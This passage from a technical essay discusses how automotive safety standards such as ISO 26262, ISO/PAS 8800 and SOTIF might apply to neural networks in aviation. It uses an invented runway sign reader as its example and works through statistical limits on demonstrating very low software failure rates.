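Salay and Czarnecki thought that neuron coverage and the neural version of MC/DC could achieve the intent of the code coverage measures, but later experiments have given this little support. They also proposed that developers analyse why a test passed or failed, because passing for the wrong reason is a form of unintended functionality. For example, a sign reader might get the right answer from the colour of the grass. This proposal has held up better, though the analysis requires some way of interpreting the network.

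ISO published a second edition of ISO 26262 in 2018, and *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) still treats it as the baseline. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, was a larger change. According to *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025), a case study of a network that estimates a battery's charge, ISO/PAS 8800 covers the AI system as a whole and the trained model, while ISO 26262 still covers conventional parts, such as the code that prepares the model's inputs, even when they belong to the AI system. Developers therefore no longer have to decide how a rule about variable names applies to a set of weights, but they still have to measure coverage of the code around the model.

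### A SOTIF analysis of the runway sign reader

ISO 21448 might be more useful to aviation than ISO 26262's coverage rules are to machine learning. The version of the sign reader that warns the crew or applies the brakes is a good test. The weakness below is invented, but it is a plausible one for a camera system:

| SOTIF term | Sign reader |
|---|---|
| Intended functionality | Warn or brake before the aircraft passes a holding-position sign without clearance |
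| Performance insufficiency | The networks often miss a red sign when glare has washed out its colour |
| Triggering condition | Low sun reflects off wet paint on the sign just after rain |
| Hazardous behaviour | The system neither warns nor brakes, and the aircraft enters a runway in use |
| Acceptance criterion | In this condition, the system misses fewer than one sign in 100 approaches |
| Test | About 300 independent approaches without a miss, for 95% confidence |

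The two-network design would not necessarily help, because both networks receive the same washed-out picture.

The project's published data requirements would not reveal the gap either. Dmitriev and colleagues tagged their images by weather and time of day. Of the 552 images in their table, 108 show rain and 324 show dawn or dusk, but the table does not give the number that show both. Even that number would leave out images of signs that are still wet after the rain has stopped, when the weather counts as fair. No tag records whether a sign is wet or the direction of the sun. The weakness is therefore partly an insufficiency of specification.

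To run the test, the team could wet real signs with a hose at sunrise and drive the camera towards them. Because the approaches must be independent, the team would need several signs and airports. If the system failed, the team could follow Clause 8 and retrain the networks, fit a polarising filter to the camera, add a position check against an airport map, or exclude this condition from the ODD.

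### What is new to aviation and what has a new name

Much of this analysis already exists in aviation. SAE International's ARP4754B (2023), a guide to developing aircraft and their systems, includes requirements validation, which means checking that the requirements are correct and complete. Its companion, ARP4761A (2023), describes the safety assessment, in which engineers list the ways each function can fail, classify the effects and look for causes, including causes shared by redundant parts. SAE International's *ARP4754B Clarification Notice* (2026) adds recommendations for applying ARP4754B.

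| SOTIF step | Nearest aviation practice | New or renamed |
|---|---|---|
| Identify hazardous behaviour and its severity | Functional hazard assessment in ARP4761A | Renamed |
| Find insufficiencies of specification | Requirements validation in ARP4754B | Mostly renamed |
| Define the ODD | Operating conditions and limitations | Renamed, with more detail for learned components |
| Set an acceptance criterion | Allowed probability for each class of failure condition | Renamed for systems, new for software |
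| Find triggering conditions for software that works as designed | Performance tests for particular functions | Partly new |
| Estimate the risk from unknown scenarios | No direct equivalent in software assurance | New |

Safety assessors would certainly list "no warning at a holding position" as a failure condition. They would then assign the software an assurance level and rely on DO-178C for the rest. Under SOTIF, engineers would also look for the light, weather or backgrounds that could make correctly implemented software miss the sign. Aviation engineers do similar work for some functions. Applicants for automatic landing approval, for example, simulate many landings in varied winds to show how often the aircraft would touch down in the wrong place. They know that wind matters and can describe how it acts on the aircraft, but nobody has a comparable list of the conditions that affect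 an image network.

Dmitriev and colleagues treat their training datasets as high-level software requirements, because the data define what the system does. They point out that the verification practices in DO-178C and ARP4754 do not explicitly address requirements of this size and complexity. Searching for triggering conditions would give reviewers a practical way to look for omissions in such data.

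Defining an ODD is not enough if no pilot is in control. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) argues that limiting safety to defined conditions is inadequate, because somebody must also keep the vehicle from operating outside them. A pilot can stop relying on the sign reader when glare fills the windscreen. An aircraft that taxis by itself would have to recognise the glare, possibly with the same camera that the sign reader uses.

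SOTIF would still not replace structural coverage. The glare problem was found because someone thought of it, but a coverage gap can reveal a function that nobody had thought of.

Drone researchers have considered the automotive standards. *Autonomous Advanced Aerial Mobility* (2023) finds that ISO 26262's guidance on safety goals and ASILs is for passenger cars, so drone developers would have to adapt the method to their own aircraft and scenarios. *Cognition Envelopes for Bounded Decision Making in Autonomous UAS Operations* (2025) cites ISO 21448. Anyone applying these standards to passenger aircraft would also have to meet much lower permitted failure rates.

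### Three billion hours

The allowed rate for a catastrophic failure condition is about one per billion flight hours. By the exposure formula used for road vehicles, showing this with 95% confidence takes 3.0 divided by 10⁻⁹, or three billion hours without an event, which is about 340,000 years of continuous operation for one aircraft.

Working at NASA's Langley Research Center, Butler and Finelli made the general argument in 1993 in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They use the same formula, in which a program's failure rate is the share of inputs on which it fails multiplied by the number of inputs per hour. They then consider three ways to show that this rate is very low.

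The simplest way to measure a system's failure rate is to run it and wait for it to fail. In one example, the allowed failure probability is 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour mission, which is ten times stricter than 10⁻⁹ per hour. A system that just meets this limit would run for an average of ten billion hours, or 1.14 million years, before its first failure. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would take 114 years on average.

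Another way is to fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate from the fall in the failure rate. In an earlier experiment, one program failed on 98% of inputs after one fix and on 0.08% after six. Butler and Finelli extended the trend for this program and five others until each met the target. Finding just the last bug that had to be fixed would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program.

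The remaining way is redundancy. Suppose three separately written versions vote once a second, and each is wrong once in a million runs. If their errors are independent, the probability that at least two are wrong together at some point in an hour is about

3 × (10⁻⁶)² × 3,600 ≈ 10⁻⁸

Without independence, it could be anything from zero to about 1%. Testing cannot settle whether the versions fail independently. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and two fail together once in ten million hours. That is about a thousand times more often than if they failed independently, yet a test lasting 100 years would probably show no joint failure. When Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than independent programs would.

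Butler and Finelli conclude that engineers must either accept a less demanding target or give up measuring the failure rate by experiment. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, similarly finds that engineers can scientifically justify only "relatively modest" levels of reliability. DO-178C takes the second option and gives no guidance on predicting software failure rates, because its committee lacked confidence in the available methods. By contrast, according to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508, the general industrial standard from which ISO 26262 derives, recommends statistical testing but notes that very high reliability is hard to demonstrate this way.

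No conventional level A program has passed a three-billion-hour test, so it would be unfair to reject a neural network merely because nobody has tested it for that long. But the missing statistical evidence matters more for a network, because people cannot trace its weights to requirements as they can trace code.

### Lower criticality, redundancy and error budgets

The burden falls quickly as the possible harm decreases. If a developer did try to demonstrate the allowed probabilities by testing alone, the event-free times at 95% confidence would be:

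| Level | Allowed rate per flight hour | Event-free hours | Continuous operation of one aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 10⁻³ | 3,000 | 4 months |
| C | 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 34 years |
| B | 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 3,400 years |
| A | 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 340,000 years |

At level C, 100 aircraft flying ten hours a day would collect the evidence in 300 days. The sign reader could run without affecting the aircraft, while a program compared its output with a map of the airport's signs. Every holding-position sign that an aircraft passed would be a test, whether or not the crew had clearance. The weights would have to stay frozen throughout, and the airports and seasons would have to resemble those in later service.

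Redundancy also reduces the burden if the parts fail in different situations. A GPS position checked against a map would back up the sign reader better than a second network, because glare on the sign does not affect it. An outdated map or a blocked satellite signal could still make the check fail.

An error budget divides the permitted risk among the safeguards. Suppose an aircraft that taxis by itself passes two holding-position signs per flight hour. Suppose also that missing a sign leads to a catastrophe only if every other safeguard fails, which happens once in 100,000 misses. The network may then miss this share of signs:

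10⁻⁹ / (2 × 10⁻⁵) = 5 × 10⁻⁵

This allows the network to miss one sign in 20,000, a rate that a developer could demonstrate with 60,000 independent encounters instead of three billion hours. But someone must justify the assumption that the other safeguards fail only once in 100,000 misses, and it must hold in the conditions where the network fails. Fog that hides a sign from the camera may also hide a second aircraft from the controller. If the other safeguards fail once in 1,000 misses, the developer needs six million encounters.

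Butler and Finelli recognise that a system with few inputs is easier to test, provided that each test is fast. If the system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, testing to their ten-hour mission target would take 1.3 years instead of 1.14 million. A computer can replay a sign encounter quickly, but collecting millions of new and representative encounters is slow.

Carmakers have not worked out how to divide the risk either. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) criticises ISO/PAS 8800 for assuming that somebody has already turned the acceptable risk for the vehicle into error rates for its AI components. The paper argues that nobody has done this for Level 3 systems, which drive themselves under limited conditions but may ask a person to take over.

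In a worked example, Abbaspour and colleagues allow the software that checks whether a car is within its ODD one false classification per ten hours, or one every 1,000 kilometres at 100 km/h. Their example vehicle target is 1,000 times stricter, at one undesired event per million kilometres, so no more than one false classification in 1,000 may lead to such an event. They propose to measure the resulting risk in tests and tighten the requirements if it is too high, but the example does not establish that the other 999 would be harmless.
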